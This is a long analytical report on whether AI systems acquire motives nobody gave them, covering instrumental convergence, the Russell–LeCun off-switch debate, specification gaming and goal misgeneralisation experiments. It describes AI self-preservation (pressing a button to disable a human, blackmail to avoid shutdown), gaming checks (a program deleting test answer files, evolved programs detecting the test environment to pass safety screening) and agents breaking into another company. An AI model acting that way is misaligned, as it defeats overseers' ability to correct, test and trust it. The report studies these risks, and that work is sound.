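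The cleaning robot shows why perfection is unnecessary. Suppose it is clumsy, and settles in its best state only 70 per cent of the time and in each of the other three 10 per cent of the time. The chance that it ends up off is

$$\tfrac14 \times 0.7 + \tfrac34 \times 0.1 = 0.25,$$

exactly as before. But a robot that rolls into the kitchen whatever its goal is not retargetable, and the result does not apply to it.

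In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner strongly disputed the common assumption that a very capable system trained by reward will try to get reward. In the training methods he had in mind, reward changes the system's parameters to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. A robot rewarded each time it eats pizza may come to seek pizza, or the smell of pizza, or may just acquire a habit of walking to the kitchen. A robot that seeks pizza will eat it even when nobody is rewarding it, whereas one that seeks reward will take the reward without the pizza. Turner came to think that the original power paper had strongly encouraged the assumption he disputed, and he added disclaimers to the paper.

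A note added to the essay in September 2023 limits his argument to "model-free" policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour without using a model of the world to plan. Programs such as AlphaZero, which searches ahead for moves that lead to a win, are closer to the planners in the theorem. But when a system's goals arise in training, nobody can determine them from the reward function, so counting reward functions doesn't show how many such systems would avoid the off state.

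### Gallow's random desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepted more of Bostrom's premises than many critics do, but still rejected most of Bostrom's list. In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) began by separating two claims that Bostrom's statement of the thesis combines. The first is that resources, technology and the other items on the list would be useful to a superintelligence if it had them. The second, which does not follow from the first, is that it would be rational for a superintelligence to pursue them. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he would rather have the time.

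Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires nobody knows. Her desires give each possible world a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies her. Gallow treated these numbers as random. He assumed that they all have the same expected value, that each is as likely to fall a given amount above that value as below it, and that learning one doesn't help predict the others. Sia chooses whichever act has the highest expected value given her desires. Gallow proved that, for any two acts in a single decision, she is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. If she has to choose between seizing a power station and leaving it alone, for example, she is equally likely to prefer either.

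This is consistent with the cleaning robot's three in four, because the two agents could care about different things. The robot chose between one end state and a door that led to three, and its rewards depended only on where it ended up. Gallow let Sia care about everything in a world, including how she brought it about. She may love calculating pi and hate to interrupt the calculation to take people's atoms, even if taking them would give her more digits in the end.

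Gallow did find some convergence. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Let $P_A(W)$ be the probability that world *W* results if she performs act *A*. The spread of values that the act might have for her is proportional to

$$\|P_A\| = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

An act with one certain result scores 1. An act with two equally likely results scores about 0.71, and one with four scores 0.5. Sia might love or hate the certain result, whereas an act with many possible results mixes good with bad, so its overall value tends to be middling. When there are three or more options, an act with a higher score is more often the best of them, and also more often the worst. Gallow thought this gave Bostrom little support, because becoming more intelligent or inventing new technology probably makes the future harder for Sia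 to predict.

Gallow also found that Sia would be biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will choose *a*. Keeping them gets her the better of two worlds by her present standards, while changing them gets her one particular world. When the values of all three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, the world with changed desires is the best only one time in three, so she keeps her desires two times in three. Gallow called this bias the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and accepted that it might make Sia unwilling to let people shut her down to change her desires.

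The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later, as one would expect from the theorem about power. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, with the same choice each day for many days, she will probably wait. But Gallow denied that this amounts to a bias towards survival. He imagined a game in which she can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, a Sia with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option at once, because playing opens up more possible futures.

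All these results concern relative likelihood. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. Gallow concluded that the biases give some reason to worry but are far from establishing Bostrom's 2014 claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. He recommended less speculation and more empirical work on what AI systems want, if they want anything.

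A defender of Bostrom could answer that Gallow's random desires are stranger than any a real machine would have, because most of them are about arbitrary details of whole worlds. Companies want machines that make sales, win contracts or finish software, and more money or computing power would help with nearly all of those. Bostrom claimed convergence for "a wide range" of final goals, which doesn't have to mean most conceivable ones. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the thesis somewhat less attractive, because Bostrom had hoped to predict a superintelligence's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its final goals.

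Gallow granted, for the sake of argument, that people should treat the desires of a carelessly designed machine as random, but he thought it fair to suspect that a machine trained for a task would tend to want to do that task. A machine whose task is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible should go to the shop, because stopping to hoard resources or develop new technology would only delay the milk. Resources and new technology would be more useful to a machine whose task is to increase a company's profits for the next fifty years.

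### Promotion and timing

Other philosophers have questioned individual steps. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, pointed out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Some philosophers say an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, and others explain promotion by how well the action fits the goal. Sharadin argued that neither account supports the dangerous kind of convergence. On the first account, whether an action promotes a goal also depends on what the action is compared with. Buying a faster computer makes the robot more likely to win than doing nothing would, but perhaps less likely than spending the same money on a chess coach.

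A machine that maximises expected value compares the expected results of all the plans it has considered and carries out the best one, so it doesn't need to decide what promotes its goal. Sharadin's criticism is therefore stronger against the general thesis, which is supposed to cover many kinds of agents, than against Omohundro's robot.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler wrote with a colleague, disputes goal preservation, the item Gallow had found most plausible. It argues that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose the machine that runs a hospital replaces its goal of curing patients with the goal of admitting them on Monday, and neglects cures from Tuesday. It has not failed to pursue a goal it held at the time, because it began neglecting cures only after curing patients had stopped being its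 goal.

The obvious reply is Bostrom's from 1999, that the machine has to decide on Monday, while it still cares about cures. Whether this makes the change irrational depends on what exactly it cared about. One reader of the Less Wrong version thought that people would plausibly build AIs that maximise something like

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time *t* and $V_{t_0}$ stands for the values the machine has now, at time $t_0$. Such a machine judges Tuesday's results by Monday's values, so it has a reason to refuse the change. The reader expected such AIs because humans are roughly like this, and because nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that are not. That is a forecast about what people will build. It is compatible with the claim that rationality alone does not require goal preservation, and if the forecast is right,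 the claim offers little protection.

### Which step fails

The argument is a good answer to the motive claim if a supplied goal means one that somebody wrote down or intended. Nobody tells Omohundro's robot to guard its switch, and its designer would not want it to. The motive claim still holds on Samuel's reading, because guarding the switch falls under what he called "subsidiary intentions".

If a goal as harmless as winning at chess can give a machine a reason to resist its owner, then supplying the goal does not ensure that people can control the machine. To resist, it needs neither Pinker's malevolent designer nor an evolved instinct for survival. LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later disagreed about this step in the argument.

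But the argument works only for a machine that plans towards goals over time. Its goals must depend on what happens after someone might switch it off, its model of the world must include the switch, and it must be able to do something about the switch that helps its goals more than it hinders them. The delivery firm's route planner meets none of these conditions. It adds up minutes for one trip at a time, its map shows roads but not its own power supply, and it can only return a route. It still would not meet the conditions if it ran a thousand times faster, but it might if it were connected to a system that could hire drivers, spend money and plan next year's deliveries.

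Anyone who doubts that AI systems are agents of this kind can therefore still make Fortnow's version of the objection. Omohundro assumed that they would be, and Turner and colleagues built the same assumption into their definitions. Neither the drives nor the theorem can show whether training a neural network produces a planner with lasting goals, or what those goals would be.

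## Scientists restate the objection, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the convergence argument to a much wider audience than the mailing lists had. The same year, Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race and Elon Musk called it more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Several well-known scientists responded with arguments that Harris and Poley would have recognised.

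Some of these scientists say that a machine *cannot* have a motive its makers did not supply, which a single counterexample would refute. Others make the weaker claim that a machine *need not* have one, however intelligent it is. Machines with unwanted motives would not refute this claim as long as people could have built them differently. But it is also less reassuring, because people may still build machines with such motives.

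### Being smart and wanting things

Pinker gave his fullest version of the objection in an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, which Popular Science printed as *We're told to fear robots*. He thought the fear came from ranking minds on a single scale, so that a machine that outranked people would domesticate or exterminate us as we have done to animals. He compared this to worrying that jets, because they have surpassed eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. Human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals, he argued, because natural selection is competitive. A designed machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to cook themselves for people to eat. In his Edge answer, Pinker had called the mistake a projection of "alpha-male psychology", and said that few prophets imagine AI developing "along female lines",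 able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

Pinker's statement that no law forces intelligent agents to become conquerors is the weaker claim. It is consistent with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which allows for both shmoos and paperclip maximisers. Pinker needed further arguments to show that people will get something closer to a shmoo.

One of them concerns machines that take their goals literally, such as one that floods a town because its task is to maintain the water level behind a dam. Pinker called these scenarios self-refuting because they require people who are brilliant enough to build an omnipotent AI but moronic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. He held that interpreting what a speaker intends is part of intelligence.

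That fits badly with his main point, because a machine can understand what its owner meant without having that as its goal, as Yudkowsky had argued against Hibbard. Companies that sell assistants have good reason to make the owner's intention the machine's goal, but whether they succeed depends on their engineering, and the machine's intelligence doesn't guarantee it.

Pinker also relied on the limits of the programs of the day. He described each as an idiot savant, and gave the example of one that captioned a picture of an impending plane crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac. He added that none had tried to take over the lab, and that he knew of no project to build an AI with general abilities. This part of his argument has held up least well, since by 2026 companies were running AI agents capable of breaking into other companies' computers. His distinction between intelligence and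 motivation does not depend on these limits.

### Fetching the coffee

In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun supported the evolutionary version with examples from two highly intelligent species. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and female orangutans do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Their argument that AI "did not need to evolve" a survival instinct is again the weaker claim. But the article ends with a much stronger one, that even if armies of superintelligent robots fought a world war, they "will remain under our command". The animal examples don't support this, because a machine can disregard an order without wanting to outrank the person who gave it.

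LeCun posted the article on Facebook in September 2019, and other AI researchers argued with him in the comments. Stuart Russell replied with a tiny Markov decision process in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the best policy includes pressing the button, however small the chance of the robot being switched off, even though nobody has given it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

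Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human will switch the robot off with probability *p*. Leaving the human alone is worth $1-p$ on average, and pressing the button is worth 1, so the robot presses it whenever *p* is above zero. This assumes that pressing is free. If it delays the coffee by a step, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ, the robot presses only when

$$\gamma > 1-p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 1-\gamma.$$

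With γ at 0.99, the machine leaves the human alone unless the risk of being switched off is above 1 per cent. Russell's conclusion therefore depends on the details of the model, but it doesn't require the machine to have emotions.

LeCun did not dispute the logic. He replied that the robot would lose its interest in preserving itself once it had delivered the coffee, which implies that it would have that interest until then. He had given up the idea that instrumental drives must be built in, and now relied on the builders to keep the machine safe. They would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended goals without safeguards, he wrote, and incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding terms to its objective later. He compared this to building cars without brakes. If the safeguards failed, people could still attack the machine physically or build a second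 machine solely to neutralise it. He thought the second machine would always win with similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

A safeguard of this kind works in Russell's model. If pressing the button carries a penalty *c*, the robot presses it only when *p* is greater than *c*, so a penalty of 0.02 is enough to protect the human when the risk is 0.01. But the penalty applies only to the button, so a robot that can lock the kitchen door gets the same benefit without the penalty. Zador inadvertently gave an example when he argued that an omnipotent robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

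LeCun's best argument was that people can correct objectives. He pointed out that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this supported his own point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The case supports both men, because Facebook did give its system a bad objective and did change it. But it could make the change because the system had no means of resisting. Omohundro's robot would resist, for the same reason that Russell's robot presses the button. LeCun thought machines would be easier to correct than people because engineers can modify their firmware, but he did not say why a machine that understood this would let them.

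By the end the two men agreed on more than their tone suggested. LeCun listed what he thought they agreed on, including that nobody can predict every consequence of a set of incentives, so objectives must be open to revision. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could modify. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem and Russell was not. Bengio also asked what would happen if an AI could foil attempts to set its objectives. LeCun proposed using equally powerful AIs to set them, much as one neural network evaluates another's output in some training methods. Bengio answered that such evaluating networks tend to be biased, and that training a network against a fixed one does not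 work.

LeCun once made the safety claim in its strongest form, writing that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell replied that nobody had designed fossil-fuel companies to endanger the climate. Climate change shows that very large harms can occur without a designer who intends them, whether or not it threatens humanity's existence.

### LeCun's position in 2026

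LeCun still has "zero concerns" about AI wiping out humanity, Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. When she asked him about OpenAI's agents, which had hacked the AI company Hugging Face that July, he said they were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes that should have confined them, and called such incidents totally preventable.

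Even if he is right that the agents did what they were asked, that evidently included breaking into another company. His explanation also weakens his 2019 argument, which relied on builders being too sensible to leave out safeguards, because he now says that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. He could answer that engineers learn from accidents, as they did with early cars and jetliners, and that people can still learn from this one. That is reasonable as long as accidents stay small enough for people to learn from them.

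LeCun is also calm because he thinks today's systems are too weak. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence. He is instead working on systems that build an internal model of their surroundings and predict how those surroundings will change. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026) summarises his view that such systems will follow precise objectives within built-in guardrails, and that domination is a trait of human evolution. Yet a machine that uses a model of the world to plan towards objectives is closer to the one in Omohundro's argument than a text predictor is, so more will depend on the guardrails if LeCun's approach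 succeeds.

### Grown rather than crafted

LeCun and Russell both wrote mostly as if engineers would choose a machine's objective. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers no longer choose in that sense, because they grow modern AIs and do not craft them. What people write is the procedure for growing one. It starts with billions of more or less random numbers, the parameters, and adjusts each of them a little after every batch of examples:

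$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is one parameter, *L* measures the error on the examples, and η sets the size of the step. The procedure is called gradient descent. For example, a model might have a single parameter, 1, which it multiplies by the input. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, it predicts 2, and its squared error is 16. With η at 0.05, one step changes the parameter to 1.8 and the prediction to 3.6. An engineer chose the rule and the 0.05, but nobody chose the 1.8. After trillions of such adjustments to billions of parameters, the engineers have a system that works. They know thoroughly how they made it, but they can't tell from the parameters what it will pursue.

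Yudkowsky and Soares add that training for success on hard tasks favours whatever gets round obstacles, so it tends to produce behaviour that looks like wanting. Soares made a similar argument in 2023 in *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. In the discussion, one person objected that he could devise a plan for destroying the world without wanting to carry it out. The reply was that he had changed the subject, because the original question was whether anyone could do such things without wanting anything at all. Soares agreed that language models did not seem to have preferences that stayed coherent over time unless somebody added prompts or software for that purpose.

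If "put in" means written down, the fact that AIs are grown is a good answer to the motive claim. But it does not by itself show that the resulting goals will be bad. For thousands of years, farmers knew nothing about the genes of wheat and still usually got the crop they intended.

Fortnow wrote *Computers Don't Want* in October 2025 as a response to the book. He had no doubt that an AI bent on destroying humanity could do it. But he thought the book goes from reasoning about AI *as though* it had wants to treating superintelligence as really having preferences and acting in its own interest. He wrote that this "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". Fortnow is among those who say that machines cannot have motives of their own. He derives this from what computing is, so no behaviour could count against it. If a machine fought to stay switched on, he could attribute that to its training too,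 and Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that training was the cause.

One of his readers replied that if human brains only compute, computation can evidently produce agents with at least a strong appearance of desires. Another cited Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting a system: from its physics, from what its designer built it to do, or from what it would do if it had beliefs and desires. The reader suggested that the last method, the "intentional stance", might be the best one for language models that flatter their users. The chess designer in Dennett's example predicted a rival program's play this way. If it is also the best way to predict a powerful AI, Fortnow can still call the AI's wants a metaphor, but people would need to use that metaphor to protect themselves.

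### Selection without survival

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, improved the evolutionary version of the objection in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, published in November 2025 (Drexler, 2025). He accepts that selection shapes AI and asks what it selects for. Animals' abilities all evolved to serve survival and reproduction, because an animal that dies leaves no more descendants. Gradient descent keeps parameter values that reduce the loss *L*, which does not include the system's own survival. Engineers then keep the designs that do useful work. Drexler compares this to breeding domestic animals. Dairy cows give far more milk than their wild ancestors did, but they need people to look after them.

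Much that an organism must do is therefore optional for an AI. People can copy it, run it for a minute to do one job, and delete it. Many machines can pool what they learn, and no single one has to last. Drexler says current systems have "responsive agency", meaning they apply intelligence when given a task, and he thinks people can organise even enormous projects this way. To build a railway, for example, one system might draft several routes and another estimate their costs. Ministers would choose a route, and the systems that built it would have authority and money only for their own stretch.

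Drexler does not think this makes AI safe. He fears systems that become very good at giving people what they appear to want, as social media already do. He also warns that language models learn from the writing of people who value their lives and seek power, and may imitate them. But he thinks a learned pattern is easier to change than a drive around which the whole system is organised.

Drexler's original title suggested that machines have no motives at all. In January 2026 he renamed the essay and revised it substantially. The new version, *The Resource Frame*, says outright that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, and that the arguments for instrumental convergence are correct when a system really pursues final goals. It claims only that basic survival drives do not emerge by default from current methods, and that people can build highly capable AI that stays steerable.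 Drexler's position is therefore a *need not* claim plus a forecast about what usually happens. An AI that resisted being switched off would not refute it, since he lists several ways that could happen.

He argues that the burden of proof lies with the other side. If $C(x)$ means that *x* is a highly capable AI and $D(x)$ that it is a dangerously autonomous agent, then he takes the alarming view to require

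$$\forall x\,\bigl(C(x) \rightarrow D(x)\bigr),$$

whereas his own requires only one capable system that is not dangerous. Against a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this is a fair demand. But many people who worry about AI believe only that somebody will build a dangerous one, as Clemmensen did in 1998. A safe design does not answer them unless everyone uses it, or unless the safe systems can contain the others.

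The sympathetic essay *how and why to read drexler on ai* interprets Drexler as saying that agents are possible but "need not be on the critical path" to transformative AI. It notes that he says little about cases where people would want agents anyway. One reader questioned his judgement because he had predicted in 1995 that by 2026 people would have molecular assemblers, uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. Others replied that he had foreseen a global hypertext network in 1986, and that he mostly describes what is possible without predicting when it will happen. This last point defends his claim that safe designs exist, but not his claim about defaults, which is a prediction.

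In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry draws on both Pinker and Drexler and goes further than either. He writes that existing systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, and that a language model that nobody asks anything will sit there "until the end of time". He thinks the word "goal" misleads people by covering both the lasting drives of animals and the narrow targets of programs. He says the same of "deception". A moth whose wings deceive predators has no intentions, he argues, but its genes spread if the trick works, whereas a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving people.

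Before deployment, however, if a model gets a higher score by misleading the people or programs grading its answers, training strengthens the parameters that produced the misleading answer. This is a feedback loop of roughly the kind Boudry says is missing, although it isn't reproduction. He accepts that AIs copying themselves in the wild might acquire real drives after millions of rounds of selection, and he supports a ban on releasing them. Some of his readers thought he was looking for the danger in the wrong place. They cited the Hugging Face incident, and one pointed out that agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time and that this period keeps getting longer.

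### The Extropians again

On 21 November 2025, the day Drexler's essay appeared, Keith Henson forwarded it to the Extropians' current chat list and a related group, extropolis. He said he had given a fictional AI a few human motives, mainly a desire to be well regarded by people and other AIs, and asked how that might go wrong.

John Clark replied the next day that he was surprised Drexler was still making this argument, when AIs had already resorted to blackmail to avoid being turned off. (Such experiments come later in this report.) He was answering the title more than the essay, which allows for self-preserving behaviour. Clark also claimed that Turing had proved that a mind with one fixed top goal could not work, because it could get caught in an endless loop. He thought boredom had evolved to prevent this. Turing's proof showed only that no general method can tell, for every program,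 whether it will ever finish. A machine can give up a fruitless search after an hour and try another route to the same goal, so it can have something like boredom and still keep a fixed top goal.

Brent Allsop, another subscriber, thought robots would lack the pleasures that evolution gave people but could still acquire "logical" motives, because he took it as self-evident that existing is better than not existing. This resembles Yudkowsky's 1999 derivation, and Bostrom's reply still applies, since a machine could accept that existence is better and not act on that belief.

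Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky, all veterans of the old list, met online in January 2026. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose author says he belongs to the transhumanist camp, describes the debate. Yudkowsky now regarded Friendly AI as a failed project because people cannot inspect how language models work, and he thought it nearly impossible to align a system they do not understand. Other participants expected language models to help build a successor that might reason in a way people could follow. Max More stressed the danger of *not* building advanced AI, since everyone alive is ageing and AI could help.

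Some participants preferred several imperfect safeguards to Yudkowsky's demand for a perfect one. If each of three layers independently stops 90 per cent of failures, only one failure in a thousand gets through:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001.$$

The calculation works for random faults, but a machine looking for a way out would test each layer in turn and remember what it learned, so the layers would no longer be independent. How much protection they give therefore depends on whether the machine has a motive to get through them.

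In Mindplex's account, none of the optimists based their optimism on machines having no motives of their own. The article warns that AIs will find ways to free themselves if people treat them as slaves, and expresses hope for coexistence through trade and mutual concessions. Vita-More told the others that they were all good people who had known each other for decades, and that even they were not aligned. But people who disagree can live together partly because none of them can overpower all the rest. Bengio had warned LeCun in 2019 that AI might make power less evenly spread.

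## Goals nobody wrote in evolved and trained systems, 2018 to 2022

Yudkowsky and Soares argued in 2025 that engineers grow modern AIs and so do not choose what the machines pursue. By then, researchers had studied this problem for several years in evolved programs and small game-playing agents. These systems are much simpler than language models, so it is easier to list what went into them and compare that with what they did.

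### What a training step puts in

In conventional software, programmers write the steps the machine will take. In reinforcement learning, they write a rule that awards points and a procedure that changes the machine's parameters after it scores, and that procedure produces the behaviour.

An invented game with only two parameters shows what this involves. A character can step left or right, and gets 10 points for touching a coin. The parameter *a* is its pull to the right, wherever the coin is, and *b* is its pull towards the coin. Let *c* be 1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The character steps right with probability

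$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bc)}}.$$

When a step to the right earns *R* points, the procedure makes that step more likely in future:

$$a \leftarrow a + \eta R(1-P), \qquad b \leftarrow b + \eta R(1-P)\,c.$$

Suppose the random starting values are 0.3 for *a* and −0.2 for *b*, the coin is on the right, and η is 0.1. The character steps right with probability 0.52. If it does, it gets 10 points, and both parameters rise by about 0.475, which raises the probability of stepping right to 0.74. After many such steps the character goes right almost every time and gets the coin.

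But if the coin is on the right in every training level, *a* and *b* always rise by the same amount, so *a* stays 0.5 above *b* however long training lasts. When the coin is later on the left, the probability of stepping right depends on *a* − *b*, and the character walks away from the coin 62 per cent of the time. If the two starting values had been swapped, it would have walked towards the coin 62 per cent of the time.

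The designers supplied the game, the points, the procedure and the levels, and they correctly rewarded the character only for touching the coin. Yet its preference for going right came from two random numbers. Real networks have far more parameters and learn some patterns more easily than others, so the outcome seldom depends so plainly on chance. But real training also uses only the moves and the points, not the designer's reason for awarding them.

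### Scoring well in the wrong way

Most early examples of unwanted behaviour had a simpler cause, a bad scoring rule written by the designers. Researchers who breed programs with genetic algorithms and similar methods had told one another such stories for years but seldom published them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presented 32 of them, chosen from 90 submissions. Many concern fitness functions of the kind Harris described in 1999.

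Peter Krcah wanted to breed simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few were tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then scored each creature by how high it raised the block that had started lowest. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and instead of jumping, they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell over head first, so that the foot swung up into the air.

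GenProg repairs faulty programs by breeding altered versions and favouring those that pass more tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the tests then gave a perfect score to every program being bred.

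This is *specification gaming*, and it fits the saying that a machine does what people tell it to do well. Krcah asked for a high block, and the system produced one. Samuel could have called the empty list a means to an end that people supplied, which was passing the tests. These cases count only against reading "put in" as "intended" and against Pinker's assumption that bad results need bad designers.

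These cases also lend some support to Pinker's confidence in correction, since the researchers noticed the failures and usually fixed them. But the researchers could see the results, and nothing was at stake. Even so, Krcah's first correction failed, and a group of physicists gave up after a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms exploited two successive errors in their model. Lehman and colleagues deliberately picked striking stories, so we can't infer from the collection how often such failures happen.

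The self-copying programs in an experiment by Charles Ofria are harder to describe as following instructions. They mutated often, and Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received the test environment's inputs, which were always the same. Ofria changed the inputs to match the normal environment. Programs then evolved that did the tasks that speed up copying only some of the time, so one that did them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates down each line of descent.

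Harris had joked that a program bred to survive would succeed only until he pulled the plug. Ofria repeatedly shut down the programs that failed his test, which selected for programs that passed it. Zador and LeCun could reply that these programs, unlike most AI systems, did undergo natural selection. But a company that discards every model that fails a safety test is also selecting for models that pass, whatever makes them pass.

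### An objective inside the machine

In specification gaming, the machine's behaviour still raises the score that somebody wrote. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) also claimed, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, that a trained system might have its own objective, different from the score.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) defined an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that do well by an objective explicitly represented inside it. Behaviour alone can't show whether something is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. A delivery firm's route planner is an optimiser because it compares routes by their total minutes, but people wrote that objective.

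Training is also a search through possible parameters. Hubinger and colleagues called the training procedure the *base optimiser* and its criterion the *base objective*. If training finds a network that itself runs a search, that network is a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and its criterion is the *mesa-objective*. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion training found that led to good results on the training tasks.

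They used human evolution as an example. Evolution selected organisms, roughly speaking, for passing on their genes. Plants do this without planning. People plan, but few care how common their genes become, and some decide not to have children. So a process that selects for one thing can produce planners who want something else, as Harris's own account of human motives had implied.

Hubinger and colleagues warned that they did not expect their analogy with evolution to live up to intense scrutiny. Engineers can test a network and train it again, whereas nobody examined brains or corrected their design as they evolved. The analogy implies only that a mesa-objective might not match the base objective, not that it would be dangerous. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues had no example of ordinary training producing an unwanted mesa-optimiser, and they described the conditions for one as very poorly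 understood.

Suppose a machine is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody could tell which until they tested it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported experiments much like this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). One used CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right.

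The agent, a neural network that saw only the picture on the screen, trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels. It got 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, and by the end of training it reached the coin reliably. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

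They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. They distinguished it from a failure of ability. An agent that falls into the first pit also misses the coin but does nothing else of consequence, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to cause very bad results.

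Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and more variation helped further. Similarly, in the two-parameter game, *a* and *b* change by different amounts only in a level with the coin on the left. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

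An agent can collect many coins without looking for them, because they often lie in its path. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and the original agent scored almost the same as before. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent that got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels. A trivial program that cycled through three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the agent's score might have concluded that it was trying to get the coin but was not very good at it.

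Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues bears more directly on Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions all derive from its programmer's. An agent in a maze got points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up a key always helped. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

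The agent pursued a means of opening chests in a way that interfered with opening them, as in the subgoal stomp that Yudkowsky imagined in 2001. Judged by its behaviour, it had a final goal that nobody gave it and that it had never been directly rewarded for pursuing.

The researchers had set up these experiments to produce such failures. Shah and colleagues also found one in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, gaining points for each correct sphere and losing points for each wrong one. During training, it often had a companion that knew the order, and it learned to follow the companion. Shah and colleagues then replaced the companion with one that always chose a wrong order. The agent did far worse than one that moved at random. It kept following the new companion even though it received its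 past rewards as an input and so had the information it needed to change course.

### Was the goal in the training set?

A defender of the objection can reply that people did put these goals in, by choosing a poor set of training levels. The CoinRun designers trained the agent on 100,000 levels where it succeeded by going right, and it learned to go right.

This is a good reply to anyone who finds the behaviour mysterious, and the ease of the 2 per cent remedy supports it. But the same levels were also compatible with the goal of getting the coin, so they alone cannot explain why the agent learned the other goal instead.

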